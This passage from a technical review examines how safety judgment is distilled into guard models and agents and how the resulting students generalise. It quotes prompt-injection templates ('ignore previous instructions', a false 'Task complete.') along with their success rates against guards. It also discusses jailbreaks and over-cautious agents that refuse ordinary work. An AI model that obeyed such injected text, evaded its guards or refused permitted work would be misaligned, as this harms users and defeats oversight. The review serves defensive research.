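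The guard also takes time. An average step took 7.0 seconds with Tri-Guard and 1.9 without it.

### New tasks, familiar attacks

Sun and colleagues separated training from testing better than Chen and colleagues did. They took their training tasks from four other benchmarks. They also searched the training data for text from ASB and AgentHarm and found no shared run of ten or more words.

This check rules out copied tasks, but it can miss similar scenarios. GPT-5.4 had rewritten the training tasks, so two versions of the same situation might share few long phrases. The search also covered only the test tasks and tool descriptions, not the standard wording that introduces each attack.

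That wording affects how often the attack succeeds. The main test used two templates. The first tells the agent to ignore previous instructions and strictly follow the attacker's, and the second puts "Task complete." before the same text. When the attack was in the user's message, it succeeded against Tri-Guard 19.6% of the time with the first template and 6.5% with the second, averaged over the four agents.

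The version without the two words is not always the stronger attack. When Sun and colleagues ran the same test with TS-Guard, an existing guard trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards instead of example texts), the attack succeeded 14.1% of the time with the two words and 7.9% without them.

Tri-Guard may have learned to treat the phrase "task complete" as a warning sign, whatever it means. A more sensible explanation is that a message saying to ignore the earlier request might really come from the user, since people do change their minds, while a false claim that the task is complete is harder to explain innocently. The results for attacks in tool output support this explanation to some extent. Tool output should not tell the agent to ignore its user, whether or not it first claims that the task is complete, and the attack success rates were almost equal in the two cases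 (7.6% and 8.0%). Testing harmless messages that contain the words "task complete" would help to show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how much the guard's analysis helps the agent recover tasks. When Tri-Guard chooses "update", the agent receives the analysis inside a fixed message, along with an instruction to return to the user's original task, a list of the tools it has used and a suggestion to consider a different one. The agent's own instructions also include one to follow the guard's guidance. An "update" decision with an empty analysis might therefore rescue many of the same tasks. The untuned guard could trigger the same fixed message, but it much more often chose to refuse, and a refusal doesn't trigger the message.

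### Correcting the thought instead of the action

Thought correctors avoid some of the drawbacks of blocking because the agent can continue after a correction. *MirrorGuard* gives the example of an agent that intends to change file permissions without checking what the change would affect. The corrector rewrites the thought so that the agent checks first.

Training a corrector requires pairs of unsafe and corrected thoughts, and collecting the unsafe ones on a real computer is slow and dangerous. Researchers would have to let agents damage the system and then restore it after each run. *MirrorGuard* instead used a text-only simulated computer. A language model generated the result of each action, and a structured record tracked windows and files so that a deleted file stayed deleted. The pipeline then identified insecure thoughts in the simulated runs and corrected them automatically under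 explicit security rules.

These rules and the simulator both limit what the student can learn. In *MirrorGuard*'s simulator, the files form a simple tree of folders. A plain tree has no links to other parts of the disk, so unless the designers added them, an agent there could not have the folder-link accident from the Reddit post, and a corrector trained there would have no examples of that danger.

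The student is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. It was trained on text alone but then used to correct agents that work from screenshots. On ByteDance's UI-TARS agent, it reduced the share of unsafe outcomes from 66.5% to 13.0%, while GuardAgent, an earlier guard, reduced it only to 53.9%. The student's wrongful refusal rate averaged 5.1%, against 22.2% for conventional monitoring.

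*MirrorGuard*'s result is better evidence of general learning than SafePred-8B's, because its simulated tasks differ from the test tasks in both content and format. But the training and test are not fully separate, because *MirrorGuard* designed its defence to cover the risks in OS-Harm and RiOSWorld, the two benchmarks it later used for testing. A student model can do well on a new task from a familiar category, such as fake login pages, because it has already learned how to handle that category. A danger that neither benchmark includes would be a harder test.

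The model's existing abilities could also explain the jump from text to screenshots. A vision-language model can read a screen before any safety training, and it probably knows that deleting system files is dangerous. Tri-Guard shows that an untuned model may already recognise most of the attacks in a benchmark. The benefit of training is the difference between the trained and untuned corrector, which could be much smaller than the drop from 66.5% to 13.0%.

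*MirrorGuard* and Jiang and colleagues' correctors both depend on the agent to follow the new thought, so results can vary between agents. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang and colleagues tried an aligner (a model that adjusts the agent's behaviour) in ten configurations. Usefulness rose in all ten, but safety on covertly malicious tasks stayed the same or improved in eight and got worse in two. The average over all ten would be misleading for an operator who runs one of those two.

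### Training the agent itself

When the student is the agent, no second model checks its decisions before it acts, so a benchmark of harmful actions measures the student's own choices. The closest example so far is Dai and colleagues' agent, which carried out none of 30 harmful tasks in its best setting. With only 30 tasks, the true rate at which it carries out harmful tasks could still be as high as about 10%.

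Training the agent directly can affect everything else it does. An agent that has become too cautious will also hesitate over ordinary work. The operator can switch off a guard that is too strict, but can't remove the agent's caution without undoing the training. A test of such an agent therefore needs many ordinary tasks, especially when most of the training examples were refusals, as in Dai and colleagues' work.

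### Where a higher score can come from

These reports are some evidence that a pipeline with a distilled student can make agents safer. Tri-Guard and *MirrorGuard* both reduced harm by far more than chance would explain. That may be enough for someone who only wants fewer accidents on similar tasks.

The same predictions can help or hurt an agent depending on how the system uses them, so a system's results don't establish that the student has its teacher's judgment. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a design based on SafePred with two large models as predictors and Qwen3.5-27B as the agent. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the predictor, SAR, one of the scores (higher is better), was 78.8 without predictions, 72.9 when the predictions only informed the agent, and 81.5 when they constrained it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding scores were 77.4,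 72.6 and 81.1. Neither predictor was a distilled student, but a student's score would depend on the same design choice. A good student could therefore look useless if its predictions only informed the agent, and a mediocre one could look good if they constrained it.

Combined scores make the source of an improvement even harder to identify. *SeerGuard*, a guard for phone agents, learned to predict the next screen and its risk. It raised one agent's combined safety-utility score from 0.191 to 0.596, with the weight between the two parts set at 0.8. That increase could come from blocking more harm, finishing more tasks or both. Tri-Guard's training moved safety and usefulness in opposite directions, which a combined score would have hidden.

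SafePred-8B's 94% is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies. It does not establish even the easiest of the three claims, that the student makes the same decisions as the teacher on familiar tasks. The student and Qwen3-Max could both prevent a violation by objecting to different actions, or the student could object to many harmless actions that the teacher would allow. Chen and colleagues could have measured agreement directly by counting how often the student and teacher flagged the same actions in their 158 validation examples, but they report no such figure.

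*MirrorGuard* and Tri-Guard partly support the claim about decisions on new tasks, since both were tested on tasks they had not trained on. Neither result shows whether the student reacts to the facts of a situation or to features that usually accompany danger. None of these comparisons tests the third claim, that the student's decision depends on its analysis. Each score measures only the outcome after the guard or corrector has acted, which would be the same if the student had decided first and written the analysis to match.

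A simple control would make the scores easier to interpret. On OS-Harm, a general safety prompt raised compliance from 87% to 95% without any model evaluating the proposed action. That is one point higher than SafePred-8B achieved, although the agent finished fewer tasks. Researchers could build a dummy guard that responds to every proposed action with the same reminder to check for irreversible effects and keep to the user's goal, then lets the agent try once more. In the backup case, this reminder alone might make the agent look for a second copy. A student's judgment of the particular action could explain only its improvement beyond the dummy guard's.

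## Comparisons of different teachers and filters

To isolate the teacher's effect, which the benchmark scores of whole systems can't show, researchers can train copies of one student on texts from different sources. Several groups have done this, and the stronger teacher did not reliably produce the safer student. Nearly all their tests cover mathematics, coding, or whether chat models refuse harmful requests, and none measures whether an agent avoids a harmful action.

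### Teachers of different sizes

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Each teacher wrote safety reasoning for 10,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests phrased to get past a model's safety training. Llama-Guard-3, a model that classifies chat messages as safe or harmful, removed the teachers' harmful answers. The researchers then tested each teacher's student on 250 other jailbreaks.

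Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, were better teachers than ordinary chat models, even when the chat models were told to write out their reasoning. The best reasoning model for teaching had 14 billion parameters. A version with 32 billion and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 both produced less safe students. Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger models' reasoning is too complex for a small student to learn.

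A teacher can also be too weak. One with 7 billion parameters sometimes gave harmful answers, and its student did clearly worse even after Llama-Guard-3 had removed those answers. Filters like this one check only the final answer, so poor reasoning that ended in a refusal could still reach the student.

The exact ranking of the teachers is uncertain. With 250 test prompts, a safety rate of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the order of teachers with similar results could easily change if the test were repeated. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a different model family than the student, so its size may not be the reason it did worse.

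### The student as its own teacher

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used no outside teacher in *THINKSAFE*. They started with reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests and assumed that these models could still recognise harm. They added an instruction before each harmful request saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse. Each model wrote its reasoning and a refusal, and the researchers discarded outputs that Llama-Guard-3 classified as unsafe. They then trained each model on its remaining outputs, without the added instruction, and on its ordinary answers to harmless requests.

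The experiment covered seven students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The safety average combines the rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so lower is better. Training on self-generated texts gave the best average for six of the seven students. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 19.6% to 4.5%, whereas training on SafeChain, an earlier dataset of a large outside model's answers, raised it from 19.6% to 29.4%.

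The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which became safer with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples from a larger teacher (unrelated to *STaR*). Its safety average, where lower is safer, was 13.6% with STAR-1 and 19.1% with its own texts. On harmful requests alone, it gave harmful responses in 14% of cases with STAR-1 and 25% with its own texts. However, the STAR-1 student refused 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the student trained on its own texts, and lost about three points on reasoning tests.

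These comparisons may favour the self-generated texts, because Llama-Guard-3 both selected them and scored the trained students. If a student learned to produce harmful answers that Llama-Guard-3 labels as safe, the student would appear safer than it is.

Lee and colleagues also had larger models from the student's own family write the safety texts, using the same refusal instruction. They compared teachers by the ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain and found no consistent benefit from size. But this ratio doesn't show which teacher produces the safest student. A student that gains 2 points in reasoning and 4 in safety has a ratio of 0.5, while one that gains 2 in reasoning and 20 in safety has a ratio of only 0.1.

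Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which are similar in size, each wrote training texts for the other. The DeepSeek model's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's texts, compared with 8.0 points with its own. Qwen3-1.7B was the safer of the two before training, so in this case a safer outside teacher produced a safer student than the student's own texts did. Both students got worse at reasoning, though, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when it trained on the DeepSeek model's texts.

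### The instruction and the choice of prompts

SafeChain's poor results may be due more to its filtering method than to its teacher model. It samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt that the teacher answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of being kept, so this method favours easy prompts even more than ordinary rejection sampling does.

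Lee and colleagues applied the same protocol to Qwen3-8B's own answers, without the refusal instruction. The safety average was 21.3%, slightly worse than the 19.6% before training. Replacing the outside teacher with the student improved the average by about 8 points (from 29.4% to 21.3%), and adding the instruction and relaxing the filter improved it by another 17 (to 4.5%). This breakdown is approximate because the training settings differed between some of the runs. Most of the advantage over SafeChain still seems to come from the instruction and the filter, both of which could have been used with an outside teacher.

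*EASE* provides more direct evidence that the choice of prompts matters. In a second round of training, Shi and colleagues looked for jailbreaks that the original student failed to refuse and had the teacher write reasoning for 1,500 of them. Afterwards, 6.9% of attacks on a separate benchmark succeeded, compared with 10.2% when they chose the reasoning examples at random.

The second round also taught the student when to skip the reasoning, by including 2,750 ordinary or openly harmful requests with direct answers. The student then reasoned about roughly 80% of the jailbreaks in one benchmark and none of the general questions. On a common-sense test, its responses averaged 31 tokens, compared with 317 for a student trained to reason about everything.

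Saving time this way could be dangerous for an agent. A request to free 50 GB of disk space looks like an ordinary question, so a student trained like this might delete the backup folder without writing any analysis. It would be safer to base the decision to write an analysis on the proposed action, for example by requiring one before every permanent deletion.

### Correcting the student's own answers

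Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also used the student as its own teacher, but they did not prepare the training texts in advance. The "safety tax" in the title is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own outputs and the teacher scores their tokens. Here the teacher was a frozen copy of the student with an extra safety instruction. The loss is, in outline,

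L = Σₜ KL( p_T(· | *c*, *q*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_S(· | *q*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) )

where *q* is the request, *y* is the student's answer and *c* is the instruction that only the teacher sees. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token, p_S, are from the teacher's, p_T. If the student starts a harmful answer with "Sure", the teacher's probabilities favour a different opening, and training corrects the student at that token. Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes.

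The study compared this method with SafeChain and with Lee and colleagues' method, using the same prompt source and the same five students. The table shows averages over the five students.

| Source of the training signal | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| Outside teacher (SafeChain) | 41% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
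| Student's own texts, written in advance | 17% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| Student's current answers, corrected token by token | 12% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

On-policy training beat the outside teacher for every student, by 10 to 18 points on a combined safety score, and it reduced reasoning ability very little. Of the three trained groups, the outside teacher's students refused the fewest harmless prompts. As before, the teacher isn't the only difference between the methods. Fu and colleagues chose their safety instruction from 30 candidates, whereas the SafeChain students learned from answers its makers had already collected.

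To choose the instruction, they measured how often each candidate turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. For all three models, the instruction that made the teacher safest also produced the safest student. Three instructions are few, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the teacher was the same model each time, so its behaviour changed while its knowledge stayed constant.

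The instruction may also explain why on-policy training had almost no benefit in another test. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on-policy with their ordinary refusal instruction, the safety average was 28.9%, compared with 29.7% when they used texts written in advance. The on-policy run took 37.2 hours, about twelve times as long.

It is unclear whether the method would suit risk analyses. Fu and colleagues found that teacher and student disagreed most in the first ten tokens of a response, where a chat model commits to helping or refusing. But an analysis of a deletion might begin with the same description of the folder whether it ends in "delete" or "do not delete". The important disagreement could then come 150 tokens later, or only in the action.

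### Shorter reasoning

Two equally accurate teachers can affect a student differently. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-8B as teachers of mathematics. One had been trained with a length penalty, which cut its average solution from 5,036 tokens to 4,356. The two versions' average scores on ten benchmarks were 58.98 and 58.92.

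The student, Qwen3-4B, wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct ones. The teacher's probabilities determined which tokens in a correct solution got the most credit. The student scored 58.96 with the ordinary teacher, 56.88 with the terse one, and 57.40 with the same training but no teacher. Wang and colleagues think the terse teacher favoured skipping steps that the smaller model still needed. They report one result for each teacher, so part of the difference could be chance.

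Shortening the reasoning did less damage in the chat guards that Sreedhar and colleagues trained. On standard safety tests, guards trained on one-sentence explanations and guards trained on full explanations both had an F1 score of 0.841, where F1 combines missed harm and false alarms and 1 is perfect. On custom safety policies, the one-sentence version scored 0.854, the full version 0.878, and a guard trained with no reasoning 0.845, so the one-sentence version kept only about a quarter of the benefit.

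Lee and colleagues removed all reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless examples, which had opposite effects on different students. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B had a safety average of 44.4% (lower is safer), compared with 29.5% when the refusals included reasoning and 43.7% before any training, so the bare refusals did not make it safer. Qwen3-0.6B's average improved slightly without the reasoning, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but its score on reasoning tests fell by two points. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between two formats disrupts a model's usual reasoning. This test can't separate that effect from the value of the safety reasoning itself.

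A developer who shortens risk analyses to save time should test the trained student on unfamiliar cases. "Irreversible, so stop" may be enough when the student is about to delete a backup folder that resembles the training examples, but in a less familiar case it may need to work out what the command does and whether anything else depends on the files.

### Text the student could nearly have written

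Most of these groups give a similar explanation for their results, which is that a student learns best from text it could nearly have produced itself. One measure of this is perplexity, which equals 1 when a model predicts a text perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse. For Qwen3-1.7B, the self-generated safety texts had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35. This means the model typically gave each token a probability of about 65% in the self-generated texts and 14% in STAR-1's.

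For a 200-token analysis, the student's total starting loss would be about 88 on text like its own and about 400 on text like STAR-1's, compared with 0.69 for a choice between two actions. Training on unfamiliar text therefore changes the student's wording much more than familiar text does, and those changes can damage other abilities.

Lee and colleagues also make the argument mathematically. Let *p* be the student's distribution over answers to a request, α the probability that its answer is safe, and *p*⁺ the same distribution restricted to safe answers. For any source *r* that gives only safe answers,

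KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

The first term is unavoidable, and it equals 2.3 if the student answers safely 10% of the time. The second term is zero only if the source gives safe answers in exactly the proportions the student would. An outside teacher or a refusal instruction usually increases the second term. The formula measures only how much the student has to change, so it can't be used to tell how much safer the student becomes.

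*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of wording by changing the reasoning while keeping the answers. A Qwen model learned to reconstruct the reasoning of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model in the same family, from the conversation and final answer. It then wrote new reasoning for 5,000 answers by Anthropic's Fable 5. A Qwen student with 9 billion parameters scored 68.3% on one coding test and 59.5% on another when trained on the new reasoning, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained on Fable 5's own.

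The evidence is weak, especially for the first test, where the difference is six problems out of 164. Each dataset had one training run, and the score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning ranged from 33.5% to 66.5% at different points in its run. The lead on the second test held at all five checkpoints. The paper also advertises a service that supplies this kind of rewritten reasoning.

Even if the method works, it creates a problem for risk analyses. The rewriting model receives the answer before it writes the reasoning, so the student could learn an explanation unrelated to the teacher's decision.

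Several results also show that the most familiar text is not always the best. Qwen3-8B's own safe answers, collected without an instruction, should have been the easiest to learn, yet they made the student no safer. In *TraceForge*, the same student scored only 46.9% and 24.6% when both the reasoning and the answers came from Qwen3.8-Max, a model from its own family. In *EASE*, the student learned less from the 7-billion-parameter teacher than from the 14-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller teacher was closer to it in size. The DeepSeek student became safer after training on Qwen's texts than on its own.

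An unfamiliar teacher can also help if the training method uses it selectively. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student with a Qwen teacher. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token raised its score from 31.7 to 35.3, while training without a teacher raised it to 36.9. Using the teacher only to redistribute credit within correct solutions raised it to 40.0.

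The results make more sense if wording and decisions have separate effects. Familiar wording seems to protect the abilities a student already has. But to become safer, the student needs examples of better decisions than it would make by itself. An instruction can supply these examples if the student already knows enough to recognise the danger. Otherwise, they have to come from a stronger teacher or another outside source.

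### What a matched experiment on agents would vary

*TraceForge* took its training examples from the runs of a coding agent, but it tested the student on separate programming problems and general knowledge. To find out whether a stronger teacher makes a safer agent, researchers would need to vary who makes the decision separately from who words the analysis. Four training sets could do this:

| | Analysis in the teacher's wording | Analysis in the student's wording |
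|---|---|---|
| **Strong teacher decides** | The teacher's original text | The student rewords the teacher's text |
| **Student decides, with a safety instruction** | The teacher rewords the student's text | The student's original text |

The rewording would have to preserve the facts and the decision. In the backup case, it could change how the analysis describes the missing second copy, but it could not add a claim that someone had searched for one. Both models would need the same safety instruction and information. The analyses in each set should also be similar in length, because otherwise an apparent benefit of wording could come from longer reasoning.

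Filtering makes the comparison harder because the two teachers will fail on different states. If each training set includes every example that passes the filter, the stronger teacher's set will probably cover more difficult dangers. That coverage is an advantage, but it would hide the effect of the wording. Researchers could first train on the states where both teachers gave an acceptable decision, then add the others in a second experiment.

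On-policy training would need a separate comparison because the agent acts on its own decisions during training. It may, for example, delete a backup folder at step three. The teacher can still score step four, but the backup is gone. Researchers therefore need an environment they can reset, and they need to test students on complete runs as well as single decisions.

The tests should include harmless states that look dangerous, as in *AgentBoundary*, and should be much larger than current ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-action rates of 10% and 15%, researchers would need about 700 independent dangerous states per student, whereas Dai and colleagues had 30. They would also need several runs for each training set, because one run isn't enough to distinguish the teacher's effect from swings like those in *TraceForge*.

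## Tests on unseen tasks and unfamiliar states

A student that has learned its teacher's judgment should still decide well when the task is new. SafePred-8B's score is not evidence of this, because its training examples probably came from the same tasks as its test. A student can also end up in situations its teacher never faced, for example after making a mistake. Researchers have tested students on new tasks more directly than in these situations.

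### Customer records with and without safety rules

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on new tasks in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They trained students to copy either a safe or an unsafe version of the same teacher, then compared how well each student copied its teacher on tasks it had not trained on.

The agent managed customer records in a web application. A typical task was to create an account with a specified name, phone number and state. The researchers wrote seven safety rules to replace the benchmark's own, most of which were arbitrary, such as one requiring the agent to fill in the job title before the first name. Under the new rules, for instance, the agent had to tell the user before saving personal data, and warn the user before entering a phone number without ten digits or a due date earlier than the start date.

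GPT-5.2 served as both the safe and the unsafe teacher. The safe teacher had the seven rules in its context, while the unsafe teacher had only the task. The unsafe teacher would enter a nine-digit phone number without flagging it, though it was not deliberately harmful.

Each task had nine instances with different names, numbers and dates, and any field that could hold an invalid value received one 40% of the time. The researchers kept the 30 tasks that both teachers completed in all nine instances, which gave 270 runs per teacher. This check covered task completion, so by itself it would not catch a forgotten warning. They then randomly assigned 24 tasks to training and 6 to testing, and held back two runs of each training task to test the students on familiar tasks with new values.

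The student was LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Its input included the task, the current page and the earlier actions, but not the rules, which it had to infer from the safe teacher's behaviour. Its training targets were bare commands, such as a click or a text entry, so the demonstrations contained no written risk analyses. GPT-5.2 planned before acting, but the targets did not include its plans.

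Slutzky and colleagues measured imitation error, which is how much the student's outputs differ from the teacher's on the same inputs. For the customer records, it is the percentage of the student's actions that do not exactly match the teacher's. The table also includes a second experiment, with a simulated quadcopter, where the error is on a different scale.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
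|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids forbidden zones) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (withstands pushes) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |

The two customer-record students did about equally well on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the error rate rose by 1.2 points for the unsafe teacher's student and by 9.5 points for the safe teacher's student. These figures are averages over eight repetitions, and the 9-point gap between the students on unseen tasks is larger than the sum of their standard deviations (4.1 and 2.1).

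A rough calculation suggests that the extra errors come from missed warnings. Over the same 270 task instances, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher took 2,349. If the extra 324 actions were all warnings to the user, warnings made up 12% of the safe teacher's actions. If its student copied the other 88% as accurately as the unsafe teacher's student copied everything, it missed about 22% of the warnings on familiar tasks and 91% on unseen ones. On this reading, the student learned to fill in new forms but rarely gave the warnings its teacher would have given.

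In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network learned to fly to 30 target positions and was then tested on 10 new ones. One safe teacher flew around 25 forbidden cubes. Another had trained against pushes of up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight. The table gives the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's rotor commands, relative to the size of the teacher's commands and multiplied by 10,000. On new targets, the rotor commands of the safe teachers' students were typically off by 12% and 14%, compared with 5% for the unsafe teacher's student.

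### Why safe behaviour could be harder to carry over

Slutzky and colleagues argue that the gap is partly a property of safety itself, not only a weakness of the training method. Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the right behaviour can change when the task changes slightly. If *f* assigns the right behaviour to each task, the constant is

Lip(*f*) = the largest value of |*f*(task 1) − *f*(task 2)| / |task 1 − task 2|

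over all pairs of tasks. When it is small, a student can handle a new task by doing roughly what it did on the most similar old one. When it is large, that strategy can fail badly.

Two versions of the backup request differ by one word. The first reads, "Free 50 GB. We have copied the old backups to the archive server." The second reads "have not copied". An agent that ignores safety deletes the folder in both cases, while a safe agent can delete it only in the first. A student that treats the two requests as nearly the same will imitate the unsafe agent perfectly, but when trained to imitate the safe agent, it will destroy the only backup in the second case.

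The theorem concerns a much simpler agent, which keeps a physical system close to a target. The system changes at each step according to

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ + *D* *w*ₜ

where *x* is the deviation from the target, *u* is the agent's correction and *w* is an outside disturbance. The task sets how costly each kind of deviation is, and a fixed matrix *R* sets the cost of corrections. The unsafe controller gives the best result on average when disturbances are random. The safe controller gives the best result against the worst disturbance of a limited total size. Under some conditions, the two controllers' constants satisfy

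Lip(safe) / Lip(unsafe) ≥ α³ / ( ‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖) )

Here ‖*A*‖ is the largest share of a deviation that can carry over to the next step, ‖*B*‖ is the strength of the corrections, and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ is large when corrections carry a small penalty. The factor α is at most 1 and equals 1 when the most persistent kind of deviation is also the easiest to correct and its correction carries the smallest penalty.

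The right-hand side grows without limit as ‖*A*‖ approaches zero, but when it is less than 1, the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive than the unsafe one. In one of the researchers' settings (‖*B*‖ = 0.5, ‖*R*⁻¹‖ = 1, α = 0.9), the bound is 0.243/‖*A*‖. If 5% of a deviation carries over (‖*A*‖ = 0.05), the safe controller is at least 4.9 times as sensitive as the unsafe one. If 35% carries over (‖*A*‖ = 0.35), the bound is only 0.69.

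The gap can exist even when the bound is uninformative. In a system with a single kind of deviation, a quarter of which carries over (*A* = 0.25, *B* = *R* = 1), the bound is 0.67. But one-dimensional systems can be solved exactly, and in the exact solution the safe controller is at least five times as sensitive as the unsafe one. Neither controller corrects anything when the penalty on deviations is 0. When the penalty rises to 0.15, the unsafe controller corrects about 3% of the deviation at each step and the safe one corrects 20%.

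The theorem's conditions are also restrictive. Deviations must die out quickly on their own, so that no more than about 41% carries over per step, and often less. The matrices must allow the problem to be split into separate one-dimensional problems. A milder condition also rules out some degenerate cases. Slutzky and colleagues estimated the ratio in random systems that did not have to meet these conditions, and it was still consistently above 1.

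A high Lipschitz constant is only indirect evidence that a behaviour is hard to learn. A controller that reacts five times as strongly to everything has a constant five times as large, but is no harder to copy in relative terms. The experiments are less open to this objection than the theorem because they measure error relative to the size of the correct response. In simulations of these control systems, the student of the safe controller still had 89 times the relative error of the other student on unseen tasks.

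None of this proves anything about language models, because the mathematics covers only resistance to disturbances, not the avoidance of forbidden actions, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two requests in English. But it does give reason to expect that a student model will not overcome the difficulty just by fitting its training tasks well.

### What the customer-record result leaves open

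A small student can generalise, which weakens the most obvious objection, that the student was tiny. The same model copied the unsafe teacher on new tasks almost as well as on old ones. Kang and colleagues also found that ordinary skills carry over in small students. They trained students on one set of factual questions and one set of mathematics problems, then tested them on three other sets of each kind. Learning from a tool-using teacher had a benefit over learning from written solutions alone. This benefit was especially clear on the unfamiliar sets and appeared even in a student with 0.5 billion parameters. However, a larger student might already know that a US phone number has ten digits, and would then have less to infer from the examples.

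Withholding the rules is a bigger problem for anyone applying the result to guards. SafePred-8B reads its policies each time it checks an action, so it only has to apply them. The customer-record student had to infer seven rules, some of which apply only to certain tasks. If only one of the 30 tasks involved both a start date and a due date, that task would have a 20% chance of landing in the test set, and the student would then have no way to learn the rule about those dates. Training another student with the rules in its context would distinguish a failure to infer the rules from a failure to apply them.

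It is also hard to tell how much harm the errors would do, because an exact-match score counts a warning in different words as a miss, just like no warning at all. This matters more on unseen tasks, where the correct warning may have to name a field that the student has never written about. The 91% in the calculation above could therefore include many good warnings. Slutzky and colleagues reasonably chose imitation error because safety rules change what an agent can achieve, which makes task scores hard to compare between teachers. But they also had automatic checks for rule violations. Using those checks to compare the safe teacher's student on old and new tasks would have avoided that difficulty and come much closer to measuring harm.

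A single benchmark with six test tasks per repetition is not much to generalise from. The unseen tasks closely resembled the training tasks, since all 30 involved creating or updating one of five kinds of record. The gap might be larger for tasks that differ more, and it might shrink with more variety in training. Slutzky and colleagues suspect that adding more tasks will not be enough, but they trained the customer-record students on 24 tasks every time, so this experiment can't confirm it.

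The most important difference for distilled risk reasoning is the lack of written analyses. A bare command shows that the teacher warned the user, but not why. An analysis could add that the phone number has nine digits and should have ten, and the same reason applies to an account, a contact or a sales lead. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for task representations that have a simpler relationship to safe behaviour, and a good analysis might act as one. For example, the lines "second copy: confirmed" and "second copy: none" in an analysis are much easier to tell apart than two long requests that differ by one word.

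Sreedhar and colleagues' chat guards provide some evidence for this, since full explanations gave them a slight advantage on custom safety policies. *DRAFT* (2026) reports a larger effect in models that judge agents' safety. Judges with ordinary supervised fine-tuning did well on a benchmark that resembled their training data but much worse on one with different tools and attacks. When the training and test sets were swapped, they gave nearly the same verdict on everything. *DRAFT* attributes this to reliance on surface patterns in the training set. Its own judges, which have an extra reasoning stage, held up better. But that stage happens in the model's internal representations and produces no text, so the result doesn't show that written reasoning would help in the same way.

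Written reasoning does not completely remove the problem. Dai and colleagues trained their agent on texts that stated the risk before the refusal. When another model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote those texts, the agent scored 66.25% on the states it had trained on and 55.68% on held-out tasks. Both scores left plenty of room for improvement. The percentages fit 53 out of 80 and 49 out of 88, and with samples that small the drop could be chance. Nobody appears to have repeated the customer-record study with and without the teacher's analyses, which would test whether the analyses help.

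### When the student leaves the teacher's path

At every step of the customer-record test, the student saw the teacher's earlier actions and the resulting page, but in real use it would see its own actions and their results. If 26% of its actions differ from the teacher's and the differences are independent, it has about a 5% chance of following the teacher through a ten-step task. Many of the differences would be harmless, but some would lead to pages that appear in none of the demonstrations. The safe teacher warns the user before entering a bad phone number, so its runs contain few examples of what to do after saving one without a warning.

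In the backup case, the student might have moved the folder to the trash at step three. It should then restore the folder, or at least not empty the trash. But if the teacher never moved the folder, no training example covers this situation.

Even in a familiar state, the student can write reasoning that it did not see in training. Suppose the teacher always writes "I have seen no sign of a second copy", while the student sometimes writes "Nobody has touched this folder for fourteen months". Supervised fine-tuning scores the student's action only after the teacher's sentence, so the training loss would be the same whether the student asked the user or deleted the folder after writing its own sentence.

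*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* turns this into a mathematical argument about coverage. Let τ(*z*) be how often a piece of reasoning *z* appears in training and ω(*z*) how often the student writes it at run time. Let *E* be the avoidable part of the loss on action choices, averaged over the reasoning that comes before them. Then

*E*(run time) ≤ *C* · *E*(training), where *C* is the largest value of ω(*z*)/τ(*z*)

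For example, suppose the sentence about fourteen months makes up 1% of the reasoning in training but half of what the student writes at run time. *C* is then 50. A student that chooses perfectly after the teacher's sentence but badly after the one about fourteen months would seem almost perfect in training, yet its average loss would be 50 times as high at run time. If the sentence never appears in training, *C* is infinite, and even a perfect training result puts no limit on the loss at run time.

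The student may still succeed without a guarantee. It uses the same weights whether the preceding sentences are the teacher's or its own, so what it learns to do after the teacher's may carry over. The argument also compares different pieces of reasoning in one fixed situation, so it does not cover how errors build up from step to step.

### Training on the student's own runs

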